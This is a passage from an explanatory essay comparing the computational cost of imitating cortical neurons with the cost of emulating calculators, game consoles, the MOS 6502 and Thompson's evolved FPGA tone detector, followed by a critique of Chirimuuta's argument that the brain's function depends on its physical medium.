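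The ELMs that did well had 100 to 150 memory units, while the ones that copy the neuron have 15 or 20, so these results don't show that a single cortical neuron could do such things. On an easier version of the path task, accuracy was 57% with 10 memory units, 63% with 25 and about 72% with 150. A model the size of the neuron's copy would therefore be only a little better than guessing. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about what individual neurons can learn, partly because of these sizes and partly because the training method traces errors back through every earlier time step, which biologists consider implausible. They also point out that neurons don't have the task of copying other neurons.

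### Earlier models with lower standards

Researchers were reducing dendritic neurons to short formulas long before 2021, and they often got away with far less than an ELM because they asked less of the copy. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that a simple formula predicted its firing rate:

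rate = g(a₁ f(n₁) + a₂ f(n₂) + … )

Here n₁ is the input to the first thin branch, f is an S-shaped function, a₁ is that branch's influence on the cell body and g is a final threshold. The cell had several dozen such branches. Poirazi and colleagues proposed the formula only for a brain that communicates by average firing rates. The 2021 network had to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond, so its use of seven layers doesn't contradict the two-layer formula.

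The two-layer model has worked for some other cells. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* (Tzilivaki, Kastellakis and Poirazi, 2019) argued for it in basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours. But *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* (Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler, 2019) found that it fails for the distant tuft of a hippocampal pyramidal cell, even for brief inputs too weak to cause a spike, because the branches there are not independent. Letting the cell's response feed back onto the branches fixed the model for most of the tuft, and the ELM's memory can supply the same kind of feedback.

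The most serious challenge to the view that neurons are very complicated comes from Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*. They simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from the mouse visual cortex and tuned its input until its dendrites behaved like those other researchers had recorded in living mice looking at moving stripes. They then predicted the voltage at the cell body with models of increasing complexity. A single unit that filters and sums all the inputs, then applies one nonlinear function, explained about 90% of the variance. A model with 23 units in six layers explained 91.5%. Sending every input through two parallel channels, one fast and one slow, improved the prediction more than the extra layers did.

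They also showed why laboratory tests can exaggerate the complexity. When a few dozen neighbouring synapses fired in quick succession, as in a typical brain-slice experiment, raising the share of NMDA current made the response strongly nonlinear. Under the lifelike input, the same change did little beyond shifting the voltage by a steady amount. The NMDA receptors still made the effect of each excitatory input larger and longer-lasting, but they mostly changed the weights and timing of a sum, which a simple model can include without extra computation.

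That cell's voltage behaves nearly like a point neuron's. But Ujfalussy and colleagues had removed the cell's ability to spike for the main fits, and the extra units in the larger models helped most with the large rises in voltage that cause spikes. A model can therefore explain most of the variance and still get many spikes wrong. The cell was also smaller than the layer 5 cell of 2021. In a hippocampal pyramidal cell, a two-layer model with five units explained over 95% of the variance, noticeably more than a single unit did.

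Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, kept the point neuron and repaired it. They stimulated hippocampal cells in slices of rat brain with one excitatory and one inhibitory input, separately and together. The current at the cell body was not the sum of the two separate currents. The difference followed a simple rule:

extra current = α × g₁ × g₂ × (E − V)

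The conductances g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly each input acts at the cell body, V is the voltage there, and E is the voltage that excitation pulls it towards. The coefficient α depends on where the two synapses are and when the inputs arrive, but not on their strength. With this term for each pair of inputs, a point neuron can detect the direction of a sequence of inputs, respond to coincidences and perform logical operations. People had thought all of these needed dendrites.

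The rule takes little computation when few inputs are active, though 1,278 synapses form about 816,000 pairs. It may also fail to capture the behaviour that made the 2021 cell hard to copy. Li and colleagues confirmed the rule in a simulated cell with AMPA receptors at its excitatory synapses, and an NMDA spike depends on many inputs acting together rather than on pairs.

Newer surrogate models often avoid synapses. *NOBLE* (2025) presents a single network that predicts the voltage of a human inhibitory neuron across a family of detailed models of it, 4,200 times faster than the usual solvers, though some of the speed-up may come from hardware, as with the 2021 copy. The input is a current injected into the cell, so the network doesn't have to compute how thousands of synapses interact. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from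 one neuron to an entire cell type. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) keeps the biophysical equations for the cell body and trains a small network to supply the currents from the dendrites. This hybrid is at most 10 times faster than the compartmental model it replaces, but it retains some of the biology that a pure surrogate leaves out.

### Copying in the other direction

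In 2021, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections to the factor of a thousand. One was the lack of a reverse test, in which biological units would copy artificial ones. He thought a mismatch between the two kinds of unit could easily account for a factor of 10.

Sine waves and straight lines show how this can happen. Suppose a copy must stay within 0.01 of a curve that swings between −1 and 1. To copy one cycle of a sine wave, somebody joins N evenly spaced points on it with straight segments. The largest error is at most π²/(2N²), so 23 segments are enough. To copy a zigzag, which has only two segments per cycle, they add up sine waves by the standard recipe,

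(8/π²) × (sin x − sin 3x / 9 + sin 5x / 25 − … )

and the error after m waves is about 0.2/m, at the corners. That takes 21 waves. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that a sine wave is worth 23 straight lines. Someone who ran only the second would conclude that a straight line is worth about 10 sine waves.

The reverse ratio, the number of simulated neurons needed to copy one artificial unit, could also be large. Suppose the neurons must match the unit's output to within 1% and represent numbers by how often they fire. If they fire at random times, a count of n spikes typically varies by √n, so an error of 1% requires 10,000 spikes. Producing that many in a tenth of a second would take 10,000 neurons firing ten times a second. A more efficient code might need far fewer neurons, and much of the precision may be unnecessary, since engineers can often round the numbers in a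 trained network coarsely with little loss in performance. Nobody seems to have tested how many neurons are needed in practice.

The ELM results are separate evidence for Irving's suspicion. The 2021 network has seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 units, while the ELM has about 60, counting hidden and memory units. If 896 had measured something about the neuron itself, using a different model to imitate it shouldn't have reduced the number fifteenfold.

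### Copying many neurons at once

Irving's other objection was that the factor may shrink when the model copies many neurons together. The zigzag is an example of this too. Copying its 21 sine waves one at a time, accurately enough for the copies to add up correctly, would take hundreds of straight segments, but copying their sum takes two because most of the detail in the separate waves cancels out. It is an open question whether the detail in a circuit's neurons cancels out in the same way. The factor could also grow if the copy had to match every spike, because a small error in one cell would change the input to the next.

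No one appears to have trained a network to copy a large simulated circuit as a whole and compared its size with that of the single-cell copies. There is some evidence, though, about whether complex neurons are worth using in a network that learns a task. Spieler, Martius and Levina built networks of ELM neurons with a fixed total number of parameters, which allowed either more neurons or more complex ones. The networks that best predicted the next character of Wikipedia text had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. With the smaller number of parameters, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and with four times as many parameters, it had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. An intermediate size was also best when they fixed the number of operations instead.

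They explain the result with a formula for the useful information in a layer of N neurons:

I = ½ [log₂(1 + s) + log₂(1 + s/2^β) + … + log₂(1 + s/N^β)]

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise in each neuron's output, and β is larger when the neurons repeat one another more. More complex neurons have a higher s, but because of the logarithm, each further increase in s adds less. More neurons add more terms, but the later terms are smaller. With a fixed budget, the best choice is therefore somewhere between a few very complex neurons and many very simple ones.

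These results count against the view that a neuron's complexity is all waste, since the networks with the simplest units should then have performed best. The neurons in the best networks had about as many memory units as it takes to copy the cortical cell, but this may be a coincidence, because the best number kept rising with the parameter budget. However, the comparison included only ELM neurons, and the simplest ELM neuron is not the unit engineers use in practice. Brains are also limited more by energy and space than by the number of parameters.

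The same experiments don't support equating a complex unit with a fixed number of simple ones either. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, also varied the wiring, so that each neuron in an ELM network received either neighbouring sound frequencies or a random selection. The networks recognised spoken digits better with neighbouring frequencies, but the advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory units, and it vanished with the most complex neurons. So a complex neuron can make up for poor wiring, and better wiring would make some of its computation unnecessary.

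A neuron with dendrites could replace a fixed number of point neurons without reducing the computation needed. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) compares layers with the same number of weights. For example, a layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 64 weights, and so does a layer of four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch. If the two layers did a job equally well, each neuron with dendrites would replace two point neurons, but the layer would take just as much computation.

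Neither of Irving's objections makes the point neuron a good copy of the layer 5 cell. Given the same inputs, it predicts the cell's spikes much worse than the small ELMs do, however many neurons it would take to copy an artificial unit. But closing that gap now takes a much smaller model. The 2021 network had nearly 8,000 times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire neuron, while the smallest Branch-ELM has about four times as many. Branch-ELM takes about 14 times as many operations as a point neuron if both programs process every input at every step. If both skip the silent inputs, the ratio rises to about 200, because the point neuron then needs almost no operations.

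## A calculator and a game console simulated in physical detail

Even the smallest copies of the layer 5 cell are built to match its every spike, which the neuron's job may not require. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a discussion of the 2021 experiment, using the example of a transistor. A transistor's job in a digital chip is to be on or off, but even a first approximation of its physics takes three equations with 22 parameters. Byrnes expected much of a neuron's complexity to be equally irrelevant to its job.

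Transistor equations of this kind give the current for any set of voltages at the terminals, without tracking electrons through the silicon. They describe input-output behaviour, which is also what the 2021 network reproduced for the neuron, so the comparison fits that experiment better than it may seem to. A network that copied the current precisely would need more than one unit, although one is enough for a switch. Imitation cost can therefore exceed functional cost even for a part that people understand completely.

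### Multiplying through a simulated calculator

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* applies the same reasoning to a whole device, a pocket calculator. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles (beats of the signal that keeps a chip's parts in step), but a simulation of the calculator has to track thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors. Byrnes says only that the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Some invented figures show where the difference comes from.

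Suppose the calculator's chip has 5,000 transistors and needs 10,000 clock cycles to multiply, because it works through the decimal digits one at a time. If the laptop spends 10 operations per transistor per cycle to decide whether each one is on or off, the total is

5,000 × 10,000 × 10 = 5 × 10⁸ operations.

A physical simulation must also calculate how the voltages rise and fall within each cycle. With 1,000 time steps per cycle, the total grows to 5 × 10¹¹ operations. If the full transistor equations take 100 operations per step instead of 10, it grows to 5 × 10¹². An ordinary emulator reproduces the effect of each instruction in the calculator's program without simulating the transistors. If a multiplication takes 1,000 instructions and the laptop needs 20 operations for each, the total is 20,000 operations.

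| What the laptop reproduces | Operations | Increase over the row above | Time at 10¹⁰ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 1 | – | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| The effect of each instruction | 2 × 10⁴ | 20,000 times | 2 microseconds |
| Each transistor, on or off, once per cycle | 5 × 10⁸ | 25,000 times | 0.05 seconds |
| The same, with 1,000 time steps per cycle | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 times | 50 seconds |
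| The same steps, with the full equations | 5 × 10¹² | 10 times | 8 minutes |

The last three increases come from physical detail, but the first factor of 20,000 comes from the calculator's method. Its chip lacks the laptop processor's circuit for multiplying two numbers in one step. Byrnes thinks the brain is in a similar position, because a graphics processor can do many things that neurons can't. For instance, neurons are so slow that the brain has no time for an operation with more than a few steps in a row. But the mismatch could also go the other way, if neurons do something efficiently that processors do badly.

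A program that imitates the whole calculator only has to multiply, round to the number of digits on the display, and show an error if the result is too long. Imitating each transistor's current exactly would take far more computation, and nearly all of that precision would be lost in the final answer. Irving suspected that copying neurons might similarly take less computation when the target is a whole circuit.

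Carlini (2024) built a real version of this thought experiment for the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The program runs the original software of the Busicom 141-PF, a printing calculator built around the 1971 Intel 4004 microprocessor. It does this by computing the outputs of about 200,000 logic gates, the small circuits that combine ones and zeros. A plain version would evaluate every gate 256 times per instruction, for a total of 51 million evaluations. Carlini's program recomputes only the gates whose inputs have changed, which makes it 100 to 500 times faster. It still takes about a minute to add two numbers, which took the original calculator a second.

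The gate count is a poor guide to what the calculator needs. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, although Carlini's gates also replace the calculator's memory chips. The contest limits the length of the program text, and a repetitive circuit compresses well, so Carlini repeated large parts wherever that saved text. One part of the design uses 256 adders where a few simpler gates would do. The gate count therefore reflects the contest's rules more than what arithmetic requires. Brains also evolved under constraints, and a count of their parts includes whatever those constraints required.

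### Exact and adequate copies of the Super Nintendo

In December 2025 Byrnes added a case from a 2011 Ars Technica article. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make one run in real time on a 3 GHz PC, whose clock was 1,000 times faster. Byrnes writes that adequate emulators ran perfectly well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. They needed patches for particular games and didn't always match the original picture exactly, but players were still playing the same game.

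25 MHz is probably too low for this console. ZSNES, an emulator known for its speed on cheap PCs, could run some games at full speed on chips as slow as 233 MHz, according to *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026). At 233 MHz, the exact copy needs about 13 times the clock speed of the adequate one, rather than 120 times. The gap in computation is larger, because a chip from 2011 does more in each cycle than one from the 1990s.

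Byrnes also describes DICE as a program that simulates every transistor of very old games and was too slow in 2011 to run Pong, from 1972, in real time. But according to its SourceForge page, DICE emulates logic components, which are larger units made of transistors. A mid-range gaming PC can run it at full speed, according to the Emulation General Wiki. Pong is still a striking example because a programmer who only wanted the game could write it in a few dozen lines that run on almost anything.

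The faithful Super Nintendo emulator, bsnes, reproduced what the console's chips do and exactly when they do it. It didn't simulate transistors either, so the 3 GHz processor it needed reflects an imitation cost. This makes it a closer parallel to the 2021 network than the simulated calculator is. Its author, a programmer known as Near, once said that leaving out certain behaviours would let it run four times as fast and break a dozen games at most. About three quarters of the computation therefore went on behaviour that hardly any game needed.

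Near's account on near.sh describes how the console can lose two clock cycles when an interrupt (a signal that makes the processor switch to another task) arrives during certain simple instructions. This changes the timing by at most about 0.001%, and Near spent two weeks working out exactly when it happens. Other small details had larger effects. In level 6-1 of a Speedy Gonzales game, the player has to hit a switch to finish the level, and hitting it froze the game on every emulator until Near solved the problem.

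Whether a copy is adequate therefore depends on which errors people will accept. An emulator that fails on one switch in one level is fine for nearly everyone except a player who has reached that level. Testing also cannot show that no such errors remain. Near, who wrote bsnes, explains on near.sh that "100% compatibility" meant only that people had tested every commercial game and that Near had fixed every bug they found. In an article quoted by OSnews, Near wrote that the exact timing of the video chips was still unsolved in 2020, after 15 years of work.

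People can test a simulated console by playing its games and seeing what breaks. Nobody has a comparable test for a copied neuron. If a copy gets some spikes wrong, its AUC doesn't show whether those errors are minor, like a slightly wrong colour, or serious, like the one with the switch in level 6-1.

Even the fast emulators needed a clock about 80 times faster than the console's, if 233 MHz is the right figure. A Super Nintendo game is a list of instructions for one particular chip, and an emulator has to work through them all. Someone who understood the game could rewrite it for the PC and avoid most of that work. Byrnes imagines people doing the same for the brain, by first working out its learning algorithms and then programming them in whatever way suits a computer. This requires somebody to understand the algorithms, and a detailed simulation may not help much with that.

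### What researchers learned from a simulated MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari 2600 console used a nearly identical chip. Enthusiasts in the Visual6502 project photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its transistors and all the connections between them. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502*, the first browser simulation of these transistors, which animated the chip, ran at about one clock cycle a second, a million times slower than the original. Versions without the animation soon ran hundreds of times faster.

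Better programs and faster PCs have since narrowed the gap. On a high-end processor from 2020, perfect6502 (2014) reaches a thirtieth of the speed of a 1 MHz chip. The PC uses roughly 100,000 clock cycles for each simulated cycle, or about 30 per transistor, so the 10 operations in the calculator example were roughly right. The gap is larger for a whole console. AprVisual, which simulates the transistors of the Nintendo Entertainment System (the Super Nintendo's predecessor) as switches, needs about ten seconds for each frame of video, so it runs about 600 times slower than the real machine.

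Hardware that suits the task removes most of this slowdown. One enthusiast converted the 6502's transistor list into a design for an FPGA, a chip whose logic gates users can rewire. NESdev Wiki reports that this version ran at the full 1 MHz with a clock of only about 50 MHz, because the gates all work at the same time. The same design ran at about 4 kHz as ordinary software. The simulation is therefore slow on a PC partly because the processor does only a few things at a time, while the circuit works in parallel. The same would apply to a simulated brain, which is one reason to compare numbers of operations as well as running times.

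Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience. They applied those methods to a complete record of the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They wanted to see whether the analysis would reveal the parts that engineers know are there, such as the registers that hold numbers and the circuit that adds them.

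In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 were necessary for one or two of the games but not for all three. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that the games use differently, though a researcher could easily mistake some of them for transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. In another test, the activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of them had a direct role in setting it. Some analyses did identify real features, such as the clock signal, but they concluded that the methods fell well short of explaining how the chip works.

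So the short description that makes efficient emulation possible came from the engineers rather than from a perfect record of every component, and no one has such a description for the brain. Byrnes estimates the computing power that human-level AI needs, assuming that researchers already know how to build it. One way the estimate could fail, Byrnes writes, is that researchers find an algorithm that works because of one small part and never notice that the rest is unnecessary. Byrnes compares this to the early use of attention, an operation central to today's language models, which researchers at first combined with components that later proved pointless. But Byrnes gives the possibility little weight, expecting that within three years of such an algorithm becoming widely known, somebody would work out which part matters and write a more efficient version.

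Some of the 1,565 transistors may still be needed later in a game or in other programs. The simulation was too slow to play the games for any length of time, so the tests covered only starting them up. Experiments on neurons have the same weakness when they cover only a small part of what an animal does.

### The objection that engineers designed chips for this

The on-off description works for chips because engineers carefully designed them to fit it. Chips like the 6502 follow a voltage standard in which a receiving chip treats anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. The sending chip has to deliver less than 0.4 volts for a 0 or more than 2.4 volts for a 1, so a disturbance of up to 0.4 volts doesn't change the bit received. Each gate also sends out a clean signal even if its input was slightly off, which prevents small errors from building up. The clock gives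 the voltages time to settle before the next step.

Nobody did this for neurons. Jonas and Kording give a related warning against generalising from processors to brains, because a small team designed the 6502 over a few years, while brains evolved. They add that the chip has one type of transistor and works the same way every time, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Neurons, they note, also behave partly at random and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

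Even on the 6502, the on-off description holds only where the designers made sure it would. The FPGA version passed a test of every official instruction but failed on 16 unsupported ones, whose results depend on intermediate voltages. The software from Visual6502 also simulates an idealised digital circuit, in which each wire is high, low or disconnected. *Transistor level emulation*, a forum discussion, points out that this is not a physical simulation like those of SPICE, a standard program that calculates a circuit's voltages and currents. Programmers can avoid the unsupported instructions by using only those listed in the manual. But natural selection can keep a stray physical effect if it helps an animal survive, as artificial selection has done in at least one electronic circuit.

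Still, neurons have some of the same protections. A spike is all or nothing, and the axon renews it as it travels, so small voltage differences at the cell body affect other neurons mostly by changing when spikes occur. Brains also have to keep working even though synapses often fail to transmit and cells die, which creates selection pressure against relying on very fine detail. So some simplification of this kind probably exists in the brain too, but nobody knows at what level it applies. It could be the single synapse, a stretch of dendrite, the whole neuron or a group of neurons.

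A computer engineer who commented on the post argued that each synapse has to do at least a multiplication and an addition, because the effect of a spike depends on the strength of the synapse. Byrnes replied with a deliberately simplified neuron whose synapses lie in separate clusters of ten. The dendrite produces a spike if all ten synapses in a cluster are active at once, and otherwise nothing happens. A program can compute this with an AND within each cluster and an OR across the clusters.

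With 128 clusters, this neuron has 1,280 synapses, about as many as the 2021 cell. A weighted sum of the inputs takes 2,560 operations per time step and gives the wrong answer, because with equal weights it can't distinguish ten spikes in one cluster from ten scattered across the cell. The right answer takes about 20 operations. A laptop can handle 64 bits at once, so two 64-bit words can hold the first synapse of every cluster, another two the second synapse, and so on. Eighteen ANDs combine the ten pairs of words into one pair, and one OR gives the result. The neuron does something that a point neuron with the same inputs can't do, yet it takes less than a hundredth of the computation, so a richer input-output function doesn't always require more operations.

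Byrnes doesn't suggest that real neurons are this simple. The clusters on real dendrites probably affect one another, and neuroscientists disagree about whether some synapses have finely graded strengths or just a few levels. Byrnes admits that it is very hard to judge which complications matter to the brain's algorithms, but argues that many of them don't. On this view, common sense, language and science depend mainly on learning algorithms in the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. These algorithms would have to consist of specific, understandable operations, which are unlikely to use everything that a neuron can do. This is a reasonable guess about how learning works, but it isn't evidence about neurons. Byrnes also concedes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, that brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody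 could realistically untangle.

The analogies also don't show how much computation would be saved. In the invented calculator example, simulating the transistors as switches takes 500 million times as much computation as multiplying directly. The exact and adequate console emulators differ in clock speed by a factor of 13 or 120. For the brain, Byrnes suggests a factor of perhaps 100 between simulating neurons and running the same algorithms sensibly, "stating this without justification", and gives it as one reason for considering 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

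Byrnes expects the saving to be much smaller in simple nervous systems. A microscopic worm has so few neurons that it probably has to use every quirk in how each one responds, for example to do something a little less often when it is cold. Jonas and Kording lend this some support by noting that removing a single one of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* can markedly change its behaviour. Byrnes suspects that some circuits in the human brainstem are similar. A simplified neuron that works well in a model of the human cortex could therefore fail in a model of a worm.

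## An evolved circuit that depended on the physics of its chip

Engineers can treat a transistor as a switch because they design chips so that it behaves like one. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex dropped this restriction. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to configure a chip to tell two tones apart (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The resulting circuit did this perfectly, but treating its parts as on-off switches doesn't explain how it worked.

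### Evolving a tone detector without a clock

The chip was an FPGA, which users configure by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 square of logic cells in one corner. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function of the signals it received. A complete circuit was specified by 1,800 bits, 18 per cell.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson acknowledged that this would be trivial with a clock, but he provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. The cells therefore had no obvious way to measure the length of a cycle, and many people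 thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. A PC loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. Apart from some calibration, the score was

fitness ∝ | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

The calibration gave a score of zero to circuits that merely passed their input through. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents picked at random, with better odds for higher scores. It changed an average of 2.7 bits in each of those 49. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 of the about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

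The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts, whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer, because its cells were working as continuous-voltage amplifiers rather than logic gates. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

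### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which parts the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. A program then picked cells at random, held their outputs at 0 or 1, and released them if the circuit got worse. By Thompson's count, the working circuit used 32 of the 100 cells.

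Some of the cells that had to stay active had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Researchers who later analysed the circuit found that its output depended on how long the input voltage had just been high, but they could detect no activity in the cells during that time. They could not reproduce this behaviour in a digital simulation, despite trying many different delays and stray capacitances, or in a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that some unknown capacitance on the original chip slowly charged or discharged, acting as a timer. They could not fully explain the circuit even with its complete wiring diagram and the logical function of every cell.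 A complete wiring diagram of a brain could also be insufficient to explain how the brain works.

### Moving and heating the circuit

Thompson loaded the final circuit onto a different part of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution at the new location produced a circuit with a perfect score.

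Temperature also affected the circuit's behavior. At about 31 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin on both sides. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. The circuit still worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved.

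Other evolved circuits have behaved similarly. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits whose frequencies changed with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Conventional digital designs tolerate such differences because the clock gives every cell time to settle.

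The circuit depended on one patch of silicon partly because of how Thompson ran the selection. He tested every circuit on the same patch at nearly the same temperature, so selection did not penalize circuits that relied on the quirks of that patch. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping that evolution would then find circuits that worked on all of them.

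Natural selection is closer to this proposal than to the original experiment, because genes have to build a working brain in every animal from cells that are never quite the same. A mechanism can therefore spread if it relies on physics common to all cortical neurons, such as the voltage dependence of NMDA receptors, but not if it works in only one piece of tissue. Thompson's circuit is thus a good reason not to assume that the details of a neuron have no function, though it gives no estimate of how many of them matter.

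### A cheap way to do the same job

A laptop can tell the tones apart with a counter. Suppose a program reads the input every 20 microseconds. While the voltage is high, it adds one to a count, and when the voltage drops, it checks whether the count has passed 8 and starts again from zero. The 10 kHz tone stays high for 50 microseconds at a time, so the count reaches only 2 or 3. The 1 kHz tone stays high for 500 microseconds, and the count reaches about 25. At three operations per reading, this takes

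50,000 × 3 = 150,000 operations per second.

Simulating the physics would take far more. The cells respond within 5 nanoseconds, so a simulation might need steps of a tenth of a nanosecond, or 10¹⁰ steps per second. If each of the 32 cells took 100 operations per step, which is a guess, the total would be

32 × 100 × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10¹³ operations per second,

about 200 million times as many as the counter needs. Even then the simulation might fail, because nobody knows for certain which physical effects it has to include.

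Unlike the calculator, where most of the physical detail makes no difference to the answer, Thompson's circuit depends on physical detail for its timing. Its function still takes little computation to reproduce, because a computer can measure time in another way. So even if experiments showed that the brain uses everything its dendrites can do, that alone wouldn't mean the brain's function takes a lot of computation to reproduce.

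Thompson's circuit is a less direct answer to the 2021 experiment, which measured how hard a neuron is to imitate. The circuit is difficult to simulate but probably easy to imitate. The counter, a threshold that shifts with temperature, and a rule for the mixed output between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz would reproduce nearly everything it does. The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate, even for networks that could use any internal method. Its input-output behaviour might still be more complicated than its job requires, but Thompson's result can't establish that.

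A single cell of the circuit is a better parallel to a neuron. An exact copy of that cell would have to reproduce continuous voltages, tiny delays and perhaps effects on cells it isn't connected to. Yet a few lines of code can do what all the cells do together. Irving's suspicion that each component takes less computation when the goal is to simulate a whole circuit is right in this case.

### The argument from dependence on the medium

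Exploiting the physics did save resources on the chip itself. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer, faced with the same problem and no clock, would need significantly more silicon. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), starts from savings of this kind in the brain and concludes that human-like AI isn't feasible on digital hardware. (Neuromorphic computing means building hardware modelled on nervous systems.)

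Chirimuuta calls what a system does "practically medium independent" if some formal description of the system meets two conditions. The description must account for everything the system is known to be able to do, and it must be feasible to implement in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells. "Feasible" means within the resources people can reasonably expect to have. For the brain, the description only has to account for cognitive functions.

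The argument that the brain fails this test has three premises:

1. Nervous systems use a lot of energy and material, so evolution favoured those that got the most signalling out of what they had.
2. A system gets the most signalling out of a material by using as many of that material's particular properties as possible.
3. A system that does this can't move to a fundamentally different material without a drastic increase in cost.

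Chirimuuta illustrates the second premise with a person who signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but the code then depends on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to another object. Analogue electronics can likewise use less energy and fewer components than digital electronics, but they are noisier.

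Chirimuuta's main evidence about the brain is chemical. Neurons do much of their signalling through local reactions that use little energy, often by reusing existing metabolic pathways, and they reserve spikes for fast messages over long distances. Each neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to reproduce these except with the original chemistry. Artificial networks leave out nearly all of this chemistry, and simulations that include it take too much computation to scale up even to one circuit that performs a cognitive task. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a highly simplified model of a cortical circuit that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

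The first two premises are plausible. Chirimuuta's argument requires brains to be much more efficient than a design that ignores most of what its material can do, but not optimal. Thompson's circuit supports both premises, since it had only 100 cells and no clock, and evolution would therefore have strongly favored using any helpful property of the silicon.

For the argument to work, its third premise must show that the circuit's function, and not just its mechanism, depends on the medium. The mechanism does transfer poorly, even to other silicon. The circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model, and the copy built from separate chips didn't work. But the premise fails for the function, because a laptop can perform it with 150,000 operations a second, and a person with a stopwatch could perform it for slower tones.

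Chirimuuta's definition doesn't resolve this, because it requires both a description that accounts for what the system can do and an implementation that matches the system's actual causal structure. If a counter is an acceptable description of Thompson's circuit, a system can exploit its medium heavily and still be practically medium independent. If it isn't, because nothing in the circuit counts, the circuit is medium dependent, but we still wouldn't know what resources it would take to do the circuit's job by other means.

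The premise also leaves out what the new material does well. A processor has fast, exact arithmetic and a reliable clock, among other strengths, but it makes poor use of them when it simulates biochemistry reaction by reaction. Chirimuuta leaves it to future work to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate both chemical and electrical signalling. That estimate would be useful, but even if the simulation needed an enormous amount of computation, performing the same function might need much less.

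Chirimuuta could reply that telling two tones apart is far too simple to stand in for cognition. Engineers have long known how to do it, and the task can be specified in a sentence, whereas nobody can specify what a cortical circuit does that way. For some of the circuit's functions, there may be no method that uses fewer resources than the brain's own. This is possible, but it would have to be shown for each function, and evolution's tendency to save resources doesn't show it.

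The conclusion about AI also applies only to human-like AI, by which Chirimuuta means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. If consciousness depends on the mechanism, a machine could match everything a person does and still lack consciousness. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence, so the argument doesn't exclude machines running on digital chips that do most of the work people do.

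### What models on ordinary chips can do

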